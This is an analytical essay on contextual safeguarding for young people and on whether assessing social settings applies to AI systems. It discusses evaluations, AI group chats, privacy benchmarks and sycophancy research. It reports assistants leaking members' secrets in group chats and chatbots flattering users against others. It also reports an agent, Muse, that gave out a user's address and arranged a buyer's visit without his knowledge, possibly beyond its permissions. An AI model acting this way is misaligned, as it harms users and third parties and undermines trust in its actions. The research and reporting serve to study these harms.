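Social workers assessed the friendship group, the hostel and the surrounding area. They found little or no risk within the group. The five friends gave each other emotional support and physical protection, so splitting them up would itself have been dangerous. The social workers argued for keeping them together, and the agencies agreed on a different plan.

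Under this plan, the teenagers got money for activities they could do safely together, and two of them got specialist help with drugs and alcohol. One named police officer took over when any of them went missing, because visits from many different officers had damaged relations. Hostel staff had training in adolescent development so they could tell warning signs from ordinary teenage behaviour. Some local business owners whom the five trusted agreed to look out for them and contact professionals with any concerns. The agencies, which had been blaming each other, also worked on their relationships with one another.

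The group looked like the source of danger but turned out to offer protection, and nobody could have learned this by assessing the five teenagers separately. The case is weaker evidence that the plan worked. Firmin's own framework requires measuring how safe the five and the hostel's other residents were afterwards, but she describes what the professionals did without giving any such measurements.

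### From parks to chatbots

Firmin treats the internet as part of young people's schools and friendships, not as a separate setting, because that is how they described it to her. An argument might start in class and continue on social media, or somebody might livestream a party. In an interview before chatbots were in common use, she told Fairbrother about an analyst who had reviewed peer abuse cases with an online element and found that in 90% of them, the young person and the person harming them had first met face to face.

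Even a harmful post can be easier to deal with offline. In one case, young people posted a music video threatening a rival group, and professionals at first worried mainly about the platform. The video showed a vulnerable adult's front door, and services already knew half the people in the video. The group had filmed it in a council-owned space where the community centre was locked. Staff could check on the adult, ask why the centre was shut and talk to the young people.

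Fairbrother objected that online spaces lack bystanders. Firmin replied that everyone reading a group chat is a bystander, and can challenge a post or leave. Leaving isn't always simple, though. Young people in one area complained to a social media company that others could add them back to groups they had left. Firmin also said she might change her mind if her team saw more cases in which everything happened online. AI companions could provide such cases, since a child can't have met one at school first.

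Australia's online safety regulator, eSafety, has since adapted the approach for people who work with children and families. Its September 2026 guide, *Contextual safeguarding of children and teens online*, sets out four actions for professionals: identify the online spaces where harm could occur, consider their organisation's policies, build partnerships with people who have reach into those spaces, and agree an action plan.

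The mapping activity has one version for ages 5 to 12 and another for ages 13 to 18. An adult and a child list the apps, games and websites the child uses, including AI companions, chatbots and image generators. The child marks each as safe, unsafe or unsure, and they talk about why. eSafety warns that a space can feel safe when it isn't. The adult also asks who the child meets there and whether trouble at school is carrying over into these spaces. eSafety recommends telling the child they won't get into trouble for naming something they shouldn't be using, which matters in Australia because it bars children under 16 from social media.

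Most of eSafety's practical steps for contextual safeguarding are Level 1 work, although it describes the approach as a way to assess and change environments. In its worked example, Kelly, who is 14, receives sexual messages and demands for photos through the open chat in an online game. A youth worker reassures her, and the home where she stays notifies the police and briefs her family and school. Kelly helps decide to switch off the chat, limit her contacts, and block and report the sender. These are sensible ways to help Kelly, and reporting the sender might protect other players too, but nobody in the example checks whether the game has become safer for them. eSafety's four actions end with a plan and don't include the last step of Firmin's framework, which is to measure whether the setting has changed.

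The mapping activity would help the classmate in the cartoon story up to a point. She would probably mark the year-group chat as unsafe, but the chatbot wouldn't appear on her map, because she didn't use it to make the cartoon. eSafety's activity covers one child at a time, so the pupil who made the cartoon would have a separate map and might mark the same chatbot as safe.

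## Does working on settings reduce harm, and does the lesson carry over to AI?

Child protection services have managed to adopt parts of contextual safeguarding, but nobody has yet shown that it makes children safer. Experiments in American schools provide better evidence that changing a place can protect people, though they tested the general idea rather than Firmin's framework. Whether these findings apply to AI depends on how closely a chatbot used by pupils in a year group resembles a gang in a park.

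### The Hackney pilot

The fullest test took place in Hackney, which began rebuilding its children's service around the approach in April 2017. The Department for Education paid for the work and Firmin's team helped design it. In *Evaluation of the implementation of a Contextual Safeguarding system*, Lefevre, Preston and colleagues (2020) compared Hackney before and after the change, and with three similar local authorities. They read case files and policies, interviewed staff, ran focus groups in schools, and analysed the records authorities send to the government about children in need and children in care.

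The evaluators concluded that the theory provides a "workable framework". Hackney's staff could now accept a referral about a group of friends or a recreation ground, and Hackney was ahead of the other authorities in most of this work. But such referrals were still the exception when the evaluation ended in March 2020, and Hackney was still designing its system. Starting up had taken about nine months instead of the planned three.

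The evaluators planned to interview ten young people who were getting help with harm outside the family, and to interview them again later, but they interviewed only one, and only once. Many social workers declined to pass on the invitation because it was "not the right time", and some were themselves struggling to get the young person to talk to them. Hackney also couldn't supply costs, so the evaluators couldn't judge whether the system was worth the money.

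The government records showed no clear change. Between 2016 and 2019, convictions among children in care stayed roughly level in all four authorities, and the new approach did not change the rate of referrals in Hackney. The records have no code for extra-familial harm, so the evaluators built a substitute measure from signs such as going missing, drug misuse and gang involvement. This rough measure could easily miss a modest improvement.

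Since the researchers couldn't reach the young people they wanted, they also gave questionnaires to 13- and 14-year-olds at a Hackney school that had received some help from the contextual safeguarding team and at a similar school in another London borough. They later repeated this with the next year's pupils, for a total of 440 participants. No score changed significantly in Hackney, including those for wellbeing, life satisfaction, coping and belonging. On a scale from 1 to 5, the average for feeling safe at school went from 3.87 to 3.94 in Hackney and from 3.57 to 4.08 in the comparison school. Belonging stayed at 2.94 in Hackney and rose from 2.62 to 3.17 in the comparison school.

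The school without the new approach did better on these figures, but the comparison is weak evidence. The Hackney pupils answered both surveys in November, while the other school's pupils answered the first in April and the second in December, at quite different points in the school year. Hackney's "before" survey also took place 19 months after the project had started.

A few children could also change the results substantially. The evaluation reports that sense of community fell in the comparison school, from 1.32 to 1.13 on a scale from 0 to 4, but its own table shows the average rising among both boys and girls. This is probably because the analysis gave the about two pupils whose gender was recorded as "other" as much combined weight as all the boys or all the girls.

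Lefevre and colleagues thought it was too early to expect better outcomes and suggested waiting another two or three years. That seems fair, since the system was only half-built. They were also confident that the delay didn't reflect a weakness in the approach, which is harder to know. By then, four of the evaluators had joined a research project with Firmin, and Lefevre sat on the steering group for extending contextual safeguarding to other areas. They declared these links and said their findings were unbiased. The report describes very few good outcomes, so it's hard to accuse them of hiding poor results.

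### What later studies measured

*Green Lights and Red Flags* (Firmin and Lloyd, 2022) followed five authorities in England and Wales that were trying the approach. The researchers scored each authority on the four parts of the framework at four stages of a case, from referral to response. They gave 0 for little or no evidence of the right kind of work, 1 for partial progress and 2 for appropriate or emerging practice. Each part of the framework could earn up to 40 points across the five authorities, or slightly fewer where data were missing.

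| Part of the framework | 2019 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Targeting the setting | 10 | 27 |
| Working from child welfare law | 8 | 36 |
| Forming partnerships | 10 | 29 |
| Measuring outcomes in the setting | 0 | 22 |

This is real progress, but the people who awarded the points had developed the framework and spent three years helping the authorities use it. The scores also measure what professionals did rather than what happened to children. An authority could earn full marks for targeting a park that remained just as dangerous. Measuring whether places had become safer would have shown whether this work reduced harm, but it remained the least developed part of the framework.

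Two of the cases show how differently the same idea can turn out. After serious violence between young people on a seafront, social workers in one authority assessed the beach and arranged for more youth workers to spend time there and for cafés and guest houses to help look out for teenagers. In another authority, staff assessed an estate where criminals were exploiting a group of young people. They relied heavily on crime data, used a police website to pass on what young people told them, and noted that the work might lead to more arrests of young people. Firmin and Lloyd warn that assessments like the second could do more harm than good by extending the state's reach into friendships without making anyone safer.

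Staff found it hard to change their habits even where they believed in the new approach. In *A line in the sand*, Firmin, Lefevre and colleagues (2024) observed six organisations that were changing how they dealt with extra-familial harm, two of them through contextual safeguarding. Professionals talked about streets and friendship groups, and some planned activities for whole groups. But under most plans, they still tracked individual young people or tried to change their behaviour. In one meeting, someone asked whether anybody was mapping a group of friends, and the police offered to do it.

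Wroe, Owens and colleagues (2025), in *From 'risky choices' to 'risky contexts'?*, found a similar pattern in 40 authorities across England, Wales and Scotland, only six of which had worked with Firmin's programme before. All but one intended to deal with the places where harm happened. Many could name a dangerous park or transport hub but struggled to change it or measure whether it had changed.

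In one of the exceptions, police had referred a group of young people to social care after complaints about antisocial behaviour. Workers opened a youth space, got to know them, and learned that they regularly saw hostile comments about themselves from local people on social media. The workers then held a community event to share the young people's side of the story, and volunteers agreed to look out for them. This is about as close as the British studies come to treating an online problem as a neighbourhood problem. It illustrates what the work can look like but doesn't measure its effect.

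Lack of money explains some of the slow progress. Wilson, Diaz and Usubillaga (2022), in *Implementing the Contextual Safeguarding approach*, interviewed 18 staff in a London authority that had received no extra funding for its pilot. Eighteen months in, staff were assessing places and peer groups but hadn't begun to change any. The Children and Young People's Centre for Justice (2023) evaluated a pilot in north-west Edinburgh. The team there did good work with young people mapping where they felt safe, but never got the approach into local policy and guidance. The Centre attributed this to a lack of time and resources.

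A fair test would have to be large. Quigg, Sumnall and colleagues (2025), in *Youth Endowment Fund's Agency Collaboration Round 2*, studied a programme in ten neighbourhoods that gave each young person a key worker and also worked on the neighbourhood itself. Its aims were similar to those of contextual safeguarding, though it didn't use that name. They estimated that a *cluster trial*, which randomly assigns whole groups rather than individuals, would need about 46 neighbourhoods. Comparing areas without random assignment would take at least 14 local authorities. The Youth Endowment Fund, the charity that helped fund the programme, has no plans to evaluate it further. Even if it did, a good result might be due to the key workers rather than the work on neighbourhoods.

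### Experiments in schools

Schools are easier to experiment on than neighbourhoods because there are many of them and each has a clear boundary. In *Shifting Boundaries*, Taylor, Stein and colleagues (2013) randomly assigned 30 middle schools in New York City to four groups. More than 2,500 sixth and seventh graders, aged roughly 11 to 13, took part.

One group of schools taught six lessons on healthy relationships, gender roles, and the law on harassment and dating violence. In a second group, pupils marked on a map where they felt safe and unsafe, and the schools put more teachers or security staff in the unsafe spots. These schools also put up posters about reporting abuse and could issue their own restraining orders to keep one pupil away from another. A third group combined the lessons with these changes to the school, and a fourth did neither.

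Six months later, pupils in schools that had changed the building, with or without lessons, reported experiencing less sexual violence by peers or dating partners than pupils in schools that had done neither. The researchers' longer report, *Shifting Boundaries* (2011), puts the fall in sexual violence by peers at 32% to 47%. Lessons alone were not effective, according to WCSAP's *Shifting Boundaries*, a summary by a coalition of sexual assault programmes in Washington State. Changing the building cost schools very little.

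This is good evidence that working on a setting can protect the people in it, even where teaching individuals fails. But it comes from pupils' own reports over six months, and one result conflicts with it. More pupils said they had experienced sexual harassment, although estimates of how often it happened went down. The researchers judged the increase most likely spurious. Posters about harassment may instead have helped pupils recognise it, which would make a school look worse while it was improving.

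The trial also doesn't show why the programme worked. CrimeSolutions, the US Justice Department's database of programme ratings, rates the combination of lessons and building changes "Promising". It reports less violence but no significant change in pupils' knowledge, attitudes or intentions. If harassment fell because pupils had come to disapprove of it, we would expect their attitudes to have changed. Boys may instead have stopped groping girls in the stairwell because a teacher was now standing there. That would be evidence for guardianship, but it would do little to support Firmin's argument about unwritten rules.

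A second New York trial couldn't check the result, or show whether the programme reduced violence at all, because it had no untreated schools. Taylor, Mumford and colleagues (2015), in *Assessing different levels and dosages of the Shifting Boundaries intervention*, had planned to leave some schools without the programme, but too few schools agreed to take part. All 23 therefore received some version of it, and the researchers compared treating one grade with treating two or three, and one year with two. Treating a single grade did about as well as treating more on most measures of violence. Treating more grades was followed by fewer reports of being sexually harassed, but also, a year later, by more pupils saying they had committed sexual violence against peers.

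Taylor and colleagues report that their earlier experiment, in 123 classrooms near Cleveland, found that teaching could reduce harassment and dating violence in middle schools. The failure of one set of lessons in New York therefore doesn't show that individuals can't be taught.

An experiment in New Jersey dealt with norms more directly. The psychologist Elizabeth Levy Paluck, with Hana Shepherd and Peter Aronow, published the results in 2016, covering 56 middle schools and 24,191 pupils. They mapped who paid attention to whom in each school. They then randomly chose some of the schools, randomly picked 20 to 32 pupils in each, and encouraged those pupils to take a public stand against conflict. Over a year, these schools had 30% fewer disciplinary reports of conflict between pupils than the other schools. The effect was larger where the chosen group included more of the pupils whom others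 paid attention to.

In this study, the researchers worked with a few dozen pupils in each school and measured the result across the whole school, which is much closer to Firmin's theory than putting a guard in a corridor. The study's weakness is that it relied on disciplinary reports, which depend on a teacher seeing a quarrel and recording it. They can miss quarrels that pupils have learned to hide or have moved to their phones.

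Neither American programme tested Firmin's framework, because nobody opened a child protection case on a school or asked a social worker to lead. The New York programme also relied on extra security staff and restraining orders, which fit poorly with an approach that puts welfare before enforcement. The experiments make it more plausible that changing a setting can reduce harm, but they don't show that contextual safeguarding is a good way to do it.

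### The argument for carrying the idea over to AI

There appears to be no published study that applies contextual safeguarding by name to the evaluation of AI systems. eSafety's guide includes chatbots and AI companions, but as things to discuss with a child, not as products to test. The case for assessing deployed AI in this way is therefore an inference. It rests on four premises:

1. Whether an AI system's output hurts someone often depends on who sees it and what they consider acceptable.
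2. Dealing with one person leaves the setting as dangerous for the next.
3. Somebody is able to find out what is happening in the setting and to change it.
4. Doing this prevents harm that developers couldn't prevent more cheaply by improving the AI system.

If all four are true, whoever is responsible for a deployed AI system should have settings assessed as well as conversations.

**Harm depends on peers and norms.** This premise has the best support, although nearly all of it comes from studies without AI. The New Jersey experiment suggests that pupils judge what behaviour is normal by the classmates they watch, and there is no obvious reason for that to change when a chatbot writes the insult. A cartoon of a dropped lunch tray will probably do more harm in a year group that enjoys pile-ons than in one that finds them embarrassing. The premise is weaker for the most serious outputs, such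 as fake nudes, which do harm even in a kind school.

**Dealing with one person isn't enough.** Moving Sara away didn't protect the other girls at her school. Similarly, if a chatbot company suspended the pupil who made the first cartoon, a dozen classmates would still have their own accounts.

But a company can change its product for everyone at once, which no council can do with its parks. If it stops the chatbot from offering sequels to a joke about a real person, pupils in every year group stop seeing the offer by the next morning. Contextual safeguarding has no equivalent to this kind of change, which is neither Level 1 work with a pupil nor Level 2 work on a particular school. Where a central change would work, the comparison with Sara is misleading, because the company doesn't have to choose between treating one person and treating one place.

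A central change to the chatbot would also block some friendly jokes, and it wouldn't stop the year group from enjoying humiliation. The pupils can try a rival company's chatbot or go back to drawing by hand, so a rule that made the first chatbot safer might not help the classmate.

**Somebody can find out and act.** A school comes closest to meeting this condition. It has a head teacher, rules, and staff who know the pupils, and it can ask pupils where they feel unsafe. English councils must also by law investigate when they have reason to suspect that a child is suffering significant harm. Most adults have no comparable protection. If one member of a football club's group chat uses an AI system to mock another, no social worker will investigate, and the members might well object if one did.

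The company that made the AI system usually can't fill the gap, because it has only its own records and couldn't visit every place where people use its product. In a private chat among adults, the members themselves may be the only people with any influence.

Even where someone has the authority to act, knowing about a problem may not lead to a remedy. The British authorities learned to identify dangerous places much faster than they learned to change them. Like many of those authorities, a school that assessed its year-group chat could easily describe the setting well and then respond by sending one boy on a course. The most successful measure in New York, stationing teachers in places like stairwells, may not be available either, because teachers can't be present in a chat that the pupils run themselves.

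**It prevents harm that developers couldn't prevent more cheaply.** No study has made this comparison. The British evaluations never established what their approach cost or how much harm it prevented, and the school experiments didn't involve an AI system that could have been improved instead. The number of settings may count against assessing them one by one. Lefevre and colleagues concluded that other authorities couldn't copy Hackney's system because each would have to adapt the theory to its own area. A council can reasonably be asked to do that, but one AI model may be used in millions of settings.

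The number of settings an assessor can study also limits what harm they can find. Suppose a new chatbot feature causes a serious pile-on in one in every 1,000 year groups. If 100,000 year groups use the feature, about 100 will have a pile-on because of it. An assessor who studied 20 year groups closely would have a 98% chance of seeing none of these, and would need to study about 3,000 for a 95% chance of seeing at least one. If the feature instead made teasing somewhat worse in a third of year groups, about seven of the 20 would be affected. Close study of a few settings is therefore much better for finding common, moderate harm than for finding rare disasters.

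Time is another difficulty. Hackney's evaluators thought it might take five or six years from the start of the project to judge its effects fairly. A park changes little in that time, but an AI company may replace its model several times, so a study that long would assess a product that no longer existed. Findings about the setting might last longer. If pupils join in with a pile-on because nobody they admire objects, that will probably still be true when the next model comes out.

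These difficulties are mostly reasons not to try to repair every setting. Assessing a few settings needs less evidence to justify, because it could be worthwhile even if the remedy turned out to be a change to the product. The New York trial doesn't show how much the pupils' maps contributed, since the schools introduced them together with patrols, posters and restraining orders. There is a little evidence that examining a setting uncovers risks that people otherwise miss. According to the National Institute of Justice's *Advancing Situational and Developmental Approaches to Prevent Sexual Violence*, youth clubs that used a method for spotting risks in their surroundings identified seven to ten times as many as clubs that carried on as usual. Finding more risks may not have made the clubs safer. But a developer who learned of a risk from a handful of schools could, unlike a youth club, remove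 it from all the others.

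## What changes when an AI system joins a group conversation?

The chatbot in the cartoon story never saw the year-group chat, but some AI systems do take part in such chats. In a *multi-party conversation*, an AI system and two or more people see the same messages. The tester knows who will read each reply, so an ordinary test can include part of the social setting without a visit to a school or an office. The clearest results so far concern privacy, particularly whether an assistant that knows one member's secrets keeps them from the others.

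### Keeping one member's secrets

*MuPPET* (Ruzzetti, Emde and colleagues, 2026) tested assistants in 562 invented workplace chats. The researchers sorted fictional employees into 11 teams of 20 and chose one person in each team for the assistant to represent. The assistant had notes on that person's earlier private conversations with colleagues. These notes mixed secrets, such as an illness or an immigration problem, with ordinary work preferences. A language model wrote the notes and the chats from situations the researchers had drawn up. Each chat ended with a colleague asking the assistant a reasonable question.

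In one group chat, a finance team is planning weekend cover. The assistant represents Daniel, whose health condition makes regular weekend shifts difficult, and its notes show that he has discussed this with four colleagues. Kathy asks the assistant who can take the weekend shift. It could answer that weekdays suit Daniel better and Ralph has offered to cover weekends. If it mentions Daniel's health, the whole team will find out about it.

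The researchers tested whether the audience mattered by giving each model two versions of a task with the same chat, notes and question. In the private version, the instructions said that only the person asking would see the answer and that the assistant should avoid discussing the secret with that person. In the group version, everyone would see the answer, and the instructions named the people who shouldn't learn the secret. Another model judged whether each reply revealed the secret, directly or by strong implication. The researchers also ran the group chats with no instruction about the secret.

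| Model | Private reply, with instruction | Group reply, with instruction | Group reply, no instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 9.88% | 23.46% | 39.14% |
| GPT-5.5 | 14.22% | 26.71% | 49.02% |
| Qwen3 14B | 40.99% | 63.35% | 64.53% |
| Llama 3 8B | 45.68% | 57.14% | 58.29% |
| Qwen3 4B | 53.09% | 59.26% | 58.17% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.50% | 60.87% | 64.88% |
| Qwen3 8B | 63.58% | 70.37% | 69.22% |

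Six of the seven models leaked more often in the group version. The exception, Llama 3.1 8B, already leaked in most of its private replies. The percentages in the first two columns fit a sample of about 160 chats rather than all 562, so some of the differences amount to a small number of chats. Gemini 2.5 Pro went from about 16 leaks to 38, an increase too large to attribute to chance. Qwen3 4B had only about ten more leaks in the group, which could easily be chance.

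The rates also don't reflect that a group leak can inform 19 colleagues, while a private leak informs only one. At GPT-5.5's rates, 100 private replies would reveal a secret to about 14 people and 100 group replies to as many as 500, though some of them would already know it.

Ruzzetti and colleagues looked for the causes of the leaks by asking the models simpler questions about 200 of the chats, such as who was present, who already knew the secret and whether the whole group should hear it. The Llama models mostly leaked in chats where they also gave wrong answers about who was present. With GPT-5.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, most leaks came in chats where the model was wrong about what the group should hear, or where it answered every simpler question correctly. Apparently, a model can correctly answer whether the team should know about Daniel's illness and still reveal it to them.

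Stricter instructions helped the two strongest models a great deal. With the strictest set, GPT-5.5's leaks in group chats fell from 49% to 9%, but the share of its replies that used Daniel's legitimate preferences also fell, from 82% to 66%. A method that took the model through the privacy question step by step gave a better balance, with leaks at 13% and useful replies at 72%. The strict instructions had little effect on Llama 3 8B, and the step-by-step method cut its useful replies from 67% to 50%. A developer with a strong model could therefore prevent most of these leaks without studying any offices, but the assistant would be less helpful to Daniel.

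These leak rates don't measure how often real assistants hurt people. The researchers wrote questions that a careless reply would answer by revealing the secret, while most messages in a real office are about something else. They counted any disclosure as a leak, even one that Daniel might not mind. The chats are in English and were written by a model, and real chats are messier. The matched comparison is more trustworthy than the rates, because both versions of a chat are artificial in the same ways.

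### The arithmetic of a larger audience

Ruzzetti and colleagues describe the assistant's task as a grid of *N* recipients by *K* private facts. Each cell pairs one person with one fact, and a single inappropriate pairing is a leak. With 20 recipients and three facts, the grid has 60 cells. Suppose the assistant has a 1% chance of getting any given cell wrong. If the errors were independent, the chance of at least one leak would be:

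1 − 0.99⁶⁰ ≈ 0.45

That is 45%, against about 3% for a single recipient (1 − 0.99³).

In a group chat, however, everyone reads the same reply, so either all 20 recipients learn of Daniel's illness from it or none do. The 20 cells for each fact therefore count as one opportunity for a leak. The assistant has three such opportunities instead of 60, so the chance of at least one leak falls back to about 3%.

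Both calculations give an average of 0.6 wrong cells per reply, but leaks are common and usually reach one or two people each when errors are independent, whereas they are rare and reach 20 people each when the reply is shared. The 45% figure would be more accurate for an assistant that wrote to each member separately.

GPT-5.5's leak rate nearly doubled in the group version even though it still wrote only one reply, so multiplying cells can't explain the increase. Ruzzetti and colleagues attribute it to the difficulty of keeping track of who knows what. All their teams had 20 members, so the test can't show whether a group of five would be easier.

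Outside the test, the assistant can also properly say less as the group grows. Suppose there is a 90% chance that Daniel would be happy for any given colleague to hear a certain fact. The assistant could usually mention it to one colleague, but it could mention it to a group of 20 only about 12% of the time (0.9²⁰) if his feelings about each colleague were independent. They probably aren't, since someone who tells one teammate about an illness is more likely to tell the next, but the assistant still shouldn't mention the fact if Daniel wants to keep it from even one person in the group.

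### Small groups and two-person exchanges

Another privacy test found that models did not generally leak more private information in groups. *AgentSocialBench* (Wang and Jiang, 2026) tested eight models in more than 300 invented scenarios, some between two parties and some with three to six participants. In one group chat, four relatives plan a birthday party, and Bob's assistant has to help without revealing that he has lost his job. Across the eight models, leak rates ranged from 16% to 30% in group chats and from 21% to 30% when an assistant dealt with one other person on its user's behalf.

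Assistants leaked less in other kinds of groups. Those working for rival job candidates, who had reason to be guarded, leaked their own side's information at rates of 8% to 10%. The highest rates, 40% to 67%, came from scenarios in which several assistants worked for the same user. In one, Sarah is having chemotherapy and her friends want to plan a hike. Her health assistant has to tell her social assistant that she needs a short, shaded trail, but her friends must not learn why.

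The two results conflict less than they seem to. *MuPPET* changed the audience and kept the chat the same, so it is the better evidence that a large audience makes a model leak more. *AgentSocialBench* compared different stories, and a birthday party may be easier to handle than the two-person scenarios. Its groups were also much smaller than 20. It still gives good reason not to assume that every group is more dangerous than every pair, because what people are trying to do together also matters.

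Wang and Jiang also found that privacy instructions could backfire. They gave the assistants polite phrases to use in place of private facts, such as "has some health considerations". Full disclosures fell sharply, but assistants that would otherwise have kept quiet about a user's health now raised it in vague terms. The judge counted these hints as partial leaks, and the overall leak rate in multi-party scenarios rose from 11% to 13%. A hint is surely less harmful than a diagnosis, but in a family chat it may be enough to make relatives start asking questions.

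### ChatGPT's group chats

OpenAI abandoned group chats in ChatGPT within eight months of introducing them. It began testing them in Japan, New Zealand, South Korea and Taiwan on November 13, 2025, and started opening them to all logged-in users a week later, according to OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025). Up to 20 people could join a chat. Axios' *ChatGPT slides into our group chats* (2025) reported that ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time and named Continua as another company working on a bot for group chats.

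Several of OpenAI's design choices dealt with the group as a whole. ChatGPT didn't use its memory of anyone's private conversations, so it could not leak stored notes like the ones Daniel's assistant held. Starting a group from an existing conversation was riskier, because ChatGPT copied that conversation into the new chat. If someone under 18 took part, ChatGPT reduced sensitive content for everyone there, and parents could turn group chats off.

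The rule for under-18s depended on who was present, not on who made the request. A test that covered only the person typing would miss the reason for the rule. The rule might not have protected the classmate in the cartoon story, though, since a drawing of a dropped lunch tray isn't obviously sensitive content. ChatGPT could also use members' profile photos when somebody asked for what OpenAI called "fun personalized images". That is probably harmless among close friends, but in a year group that enjoys pile-ons, it would have given everyone an easy way to make another cartoon like that one.

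From July 9, 2026, ChatGPT users could no longer create or join group chats, and existing ones were to become read-only. OpenAI said in *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT* that it wanted to keep the product simpler and still believed ChatGPT should become more collaborative. It didn't mention safety or give figures on how groups had used the feature. The announcement gives no good reason to suspect a hidden safety problem or to conclude that the feature was safe.

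### Mockery and silence

*MuPPET* and *AgentSocialBench* measure privacy, so they can't show whether an assistant would join in when a group mocks or excludes one of its members. Group chats make that question easier to test in one respect. An assistant asked for a tenth joke about Maya in the year-group chat would have the previous nine in its context, along with any replies from her, whereas a private chatbot couldn't detect them.

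A tester could borrow the matched design from *MuPPET*. The model would get the same request for a joke about Maya twice, once with no history and once after nine other jokes about her. If it answered both the same way, the developer would have a specific problem to fix, and the test would take little more work than an ordinary one. It would be fair to expect more of an assistant that can see the group's history than of a private chatbot, which usually lacks those facts.

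An assistant's silence is harder to assess. OpenAI trained ChatGPT to decide when to speak in a group and when to stay quiet. If a dozen pupils turned on Maya without addressing the assistant and it stayed quiet, a test that scores replies would have nothing to score. Firmin counts everyone who reads a group chat as a bystander who could challenge a post, and an assistant could in principle be one too. But if it interrupted every joke between friends, the group would presumably remove it.

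Some harm in a group happens without any output from an AI in the chat. Members of a ChatGPT group could remove anyone except its creator, so pupils could have removed Maya without the assistant doing anything. When pupils share an AI-generated fake nude of a classmate, the system that made it is usually not in the chat.

### Assistants that contact other people

OpenAI's assistants still operate in shared spaces, mostly at work. OpenAI's *Introducing workspace agents in ChatGPT* (2026) describes agents that a team builds once and uses together in ChatGPT or Slack, a workplace messaging service. An agent in a Slack channel can draw on the channel's messages, according to the *Workspace agents security overview*. By default, a person has to approve any action that changes something, but the agent's builder can relax this requirement.

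In August, OpenAI's *ChatGPT — Release Notes* (2026) announced that paying subscribers can have ChatGPT act whenever a new message appears in a Slack channel. According to OpenAI's *Using Slack in ChatGPT*, someone must first add ChatGPT to the channel, and direct messages don't trigger it. If an action needs approval, the subscriber reviews it. The colleague whose message triggered the action has no part in the review, even if the action concerns them.

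Personal agents go further, because they can deal with outsiders on one user's behalf. *OpenAI unveils its Muse competitor* (Capelouto, 2026) reported that OpenAI launched its version, Dots, in September 2026 with connections to Slack and Microsoft Teams and plans for texting. By December, the company was offering Dots on a cheaper subscription, according to *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026).

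Meta launched its agent, Muse, that same month, and within days a problem arose with a sale that a user, Matt Robb, had it handling on Facebook Marketplace. *This Meta Muse incident is a scary warning about trusting AI agents* (Sood, 2026) describes screenshots in which Muse haggled with a buyer, agreed a price, gave out Robb's address and arranged a pickup, all before he realised anyone was coming. Meta was investigating, and it was unclear whether Muse had exceeded its permissions or used ones Robb had already given.

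A judge who scored Muse's messages one by one might well have passed them, since a seller has to give a buyer an address. But Robb didn't know that the buyer had the address and was about to turn up, and the visit could have been unpleasant for both of them.

An agent can also use messages that other people sent to its user. *This seems like an extreme privacy violation* (Ma, 2026) reports that Muse reminded a Meta employee to answer her sister, who had written to her on Signal, an encrypted messaging service. The employee may or may not have wanted the reminder, but her sister was a third party who had chosen an app that people use to keep conversations private. *Meta Muse AI agent raises privacy fears for non-users* (Krištopaitytė, 2026) raises the same concern about friends, relatives and contacts who have never used Muse but may appear in its memory. These are single incidents and worries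 about what could happen, so they don't show how common such problems are.

Even a polite and accurate agent can harm relations between colleagues. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, remarked that many people at the company connect ChatGPT to Slack, and that staff really dislike it when a coworker's ChatGPT asks them for help, even if they would gladly have done the same work for the coworker (quoted in Willison, 2026). This is one executive's impression of one unusual workplace, but he had no commercial reason to invent it. Evaluating the request alone would not reveal the problem, because its wording could be identical to what the coworker would have typed.

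### Advice about someone who isn't there

AI can change how two people treat each other even if only one of them uses it. Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, studied chatbots that flatter their users. In one test, they gave 11 models 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a quarrel and ask whether they were in the wrong. The forum's users had judged the poster to be in the wrong in every case, but the models sided with the poster 51% of the time on average.

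The researchers then ran three experiments with 2,405 American adults. In two of them, participants imagined being the person at fault in a quarrel and read either a flattering reply or one that agreed with the forum. In the third, 800 people recalled a conflict of their own and discussed it with a chatbot over eight turns. The researchers set up the chatbot to flatter only half of these participants.

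People who got the flattering version were more convinced that they were right. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise mend the relationship, by 28% and 21% in the imagined quarrels and 10% in the real ones. Whether the reply's tone was warm or neutral made no significant difference, and neither did telling participants that a person had written it. Participants rated the flattering replies as better and were more inclined to use that chatbot again, so training a model on users' ratings may well make the problem worse.

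The 10% figure deserves the most weight because those participants had something at stake. It measures what people said they were willing to do straight after the chat, and many of them may have apologised the following week anyway. Both groups talked to a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether people would have been better off talking to no one, or to a friend who also took their side. It also provides no evidence about the other person in the quarrel, whom the researchers never contacted.

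In an earlier version of the paper, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) offered a possible explanation. The flattering replies mentioned the other person less often and were less likely to raise that person's point of view. The analysis was exploratory, so it suggests a cause but does not establish one. If the explanation is right, a developer could test for the behaviour directly by counting how often a model asks how the other person saw the quarrel. This ordinary per-conversation test would help protect someone outside the conversation.

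It is an open question whether AI models would still flatter people in a group conversation. If both sides of a quarrel were in the chat, a model couldn't easily tell each of them that they were right. It might become fairer, or it might side with whoever wrote the most.

An AI system that hears from everyone can help people agree. In 2024, Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues at Google DeepMind published trials of an AI mediator involving more than 5,000 people in Britain. Each member of a small group wrote their view on a political question. The system drafted statements that the whole group might accept, the members ranked and criticised them, and the system revised the most popular one. Participants preferred its statements to those of human mediators, and the groups were less divided afterwards.

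This is good evidence that AI can help relations between people as well as damage them, but the conditions were favourable. The participants were strangers, discussing public policy through a fixed procedure that gave each of them a turn. They wrote to the mediator rather than to each other, so nobody could interrupt, gang up or change the subject. A year-group chat has none of those protections, and the pupils who post most would supply most of an assistant's input.

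## What do sexual deepfakes in schools show?

A *nudification tool* is software that turns an ordinary photograph of a person into a fake nude or sexual image. Such images are a kind of *deepfake*, a realistic picture or recording of something that never happened. Per-conversation tests should work better for this than for almost any other harm between pupils, because a single request can show whether a tool will make such images. But these tests don't cover what happens after the image is made, when much of the harm in a school occurs.

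### From a photograph to a school's response

A typical incident has six steps, and the company that made the tool can normally observe only one of them.

| Step | Who acts | Could the tool's maker see it? |
|---|---|---|
| Copying a photograph from social media | A pupil | No |
| Making the fake | The pupil, using the tool | Yes, if the tool runs on the company's servers |
| Posting it in a group chat | The pupil | No |
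| Forwarding it, objecting or staying silent | Classmates | No |
| Reporting it or keeping quiet | The target | Only if she learns which tool it was and complains |
| Investigating, punishing and helping | School staff, sometimes police | Only if investigators ask for its records |

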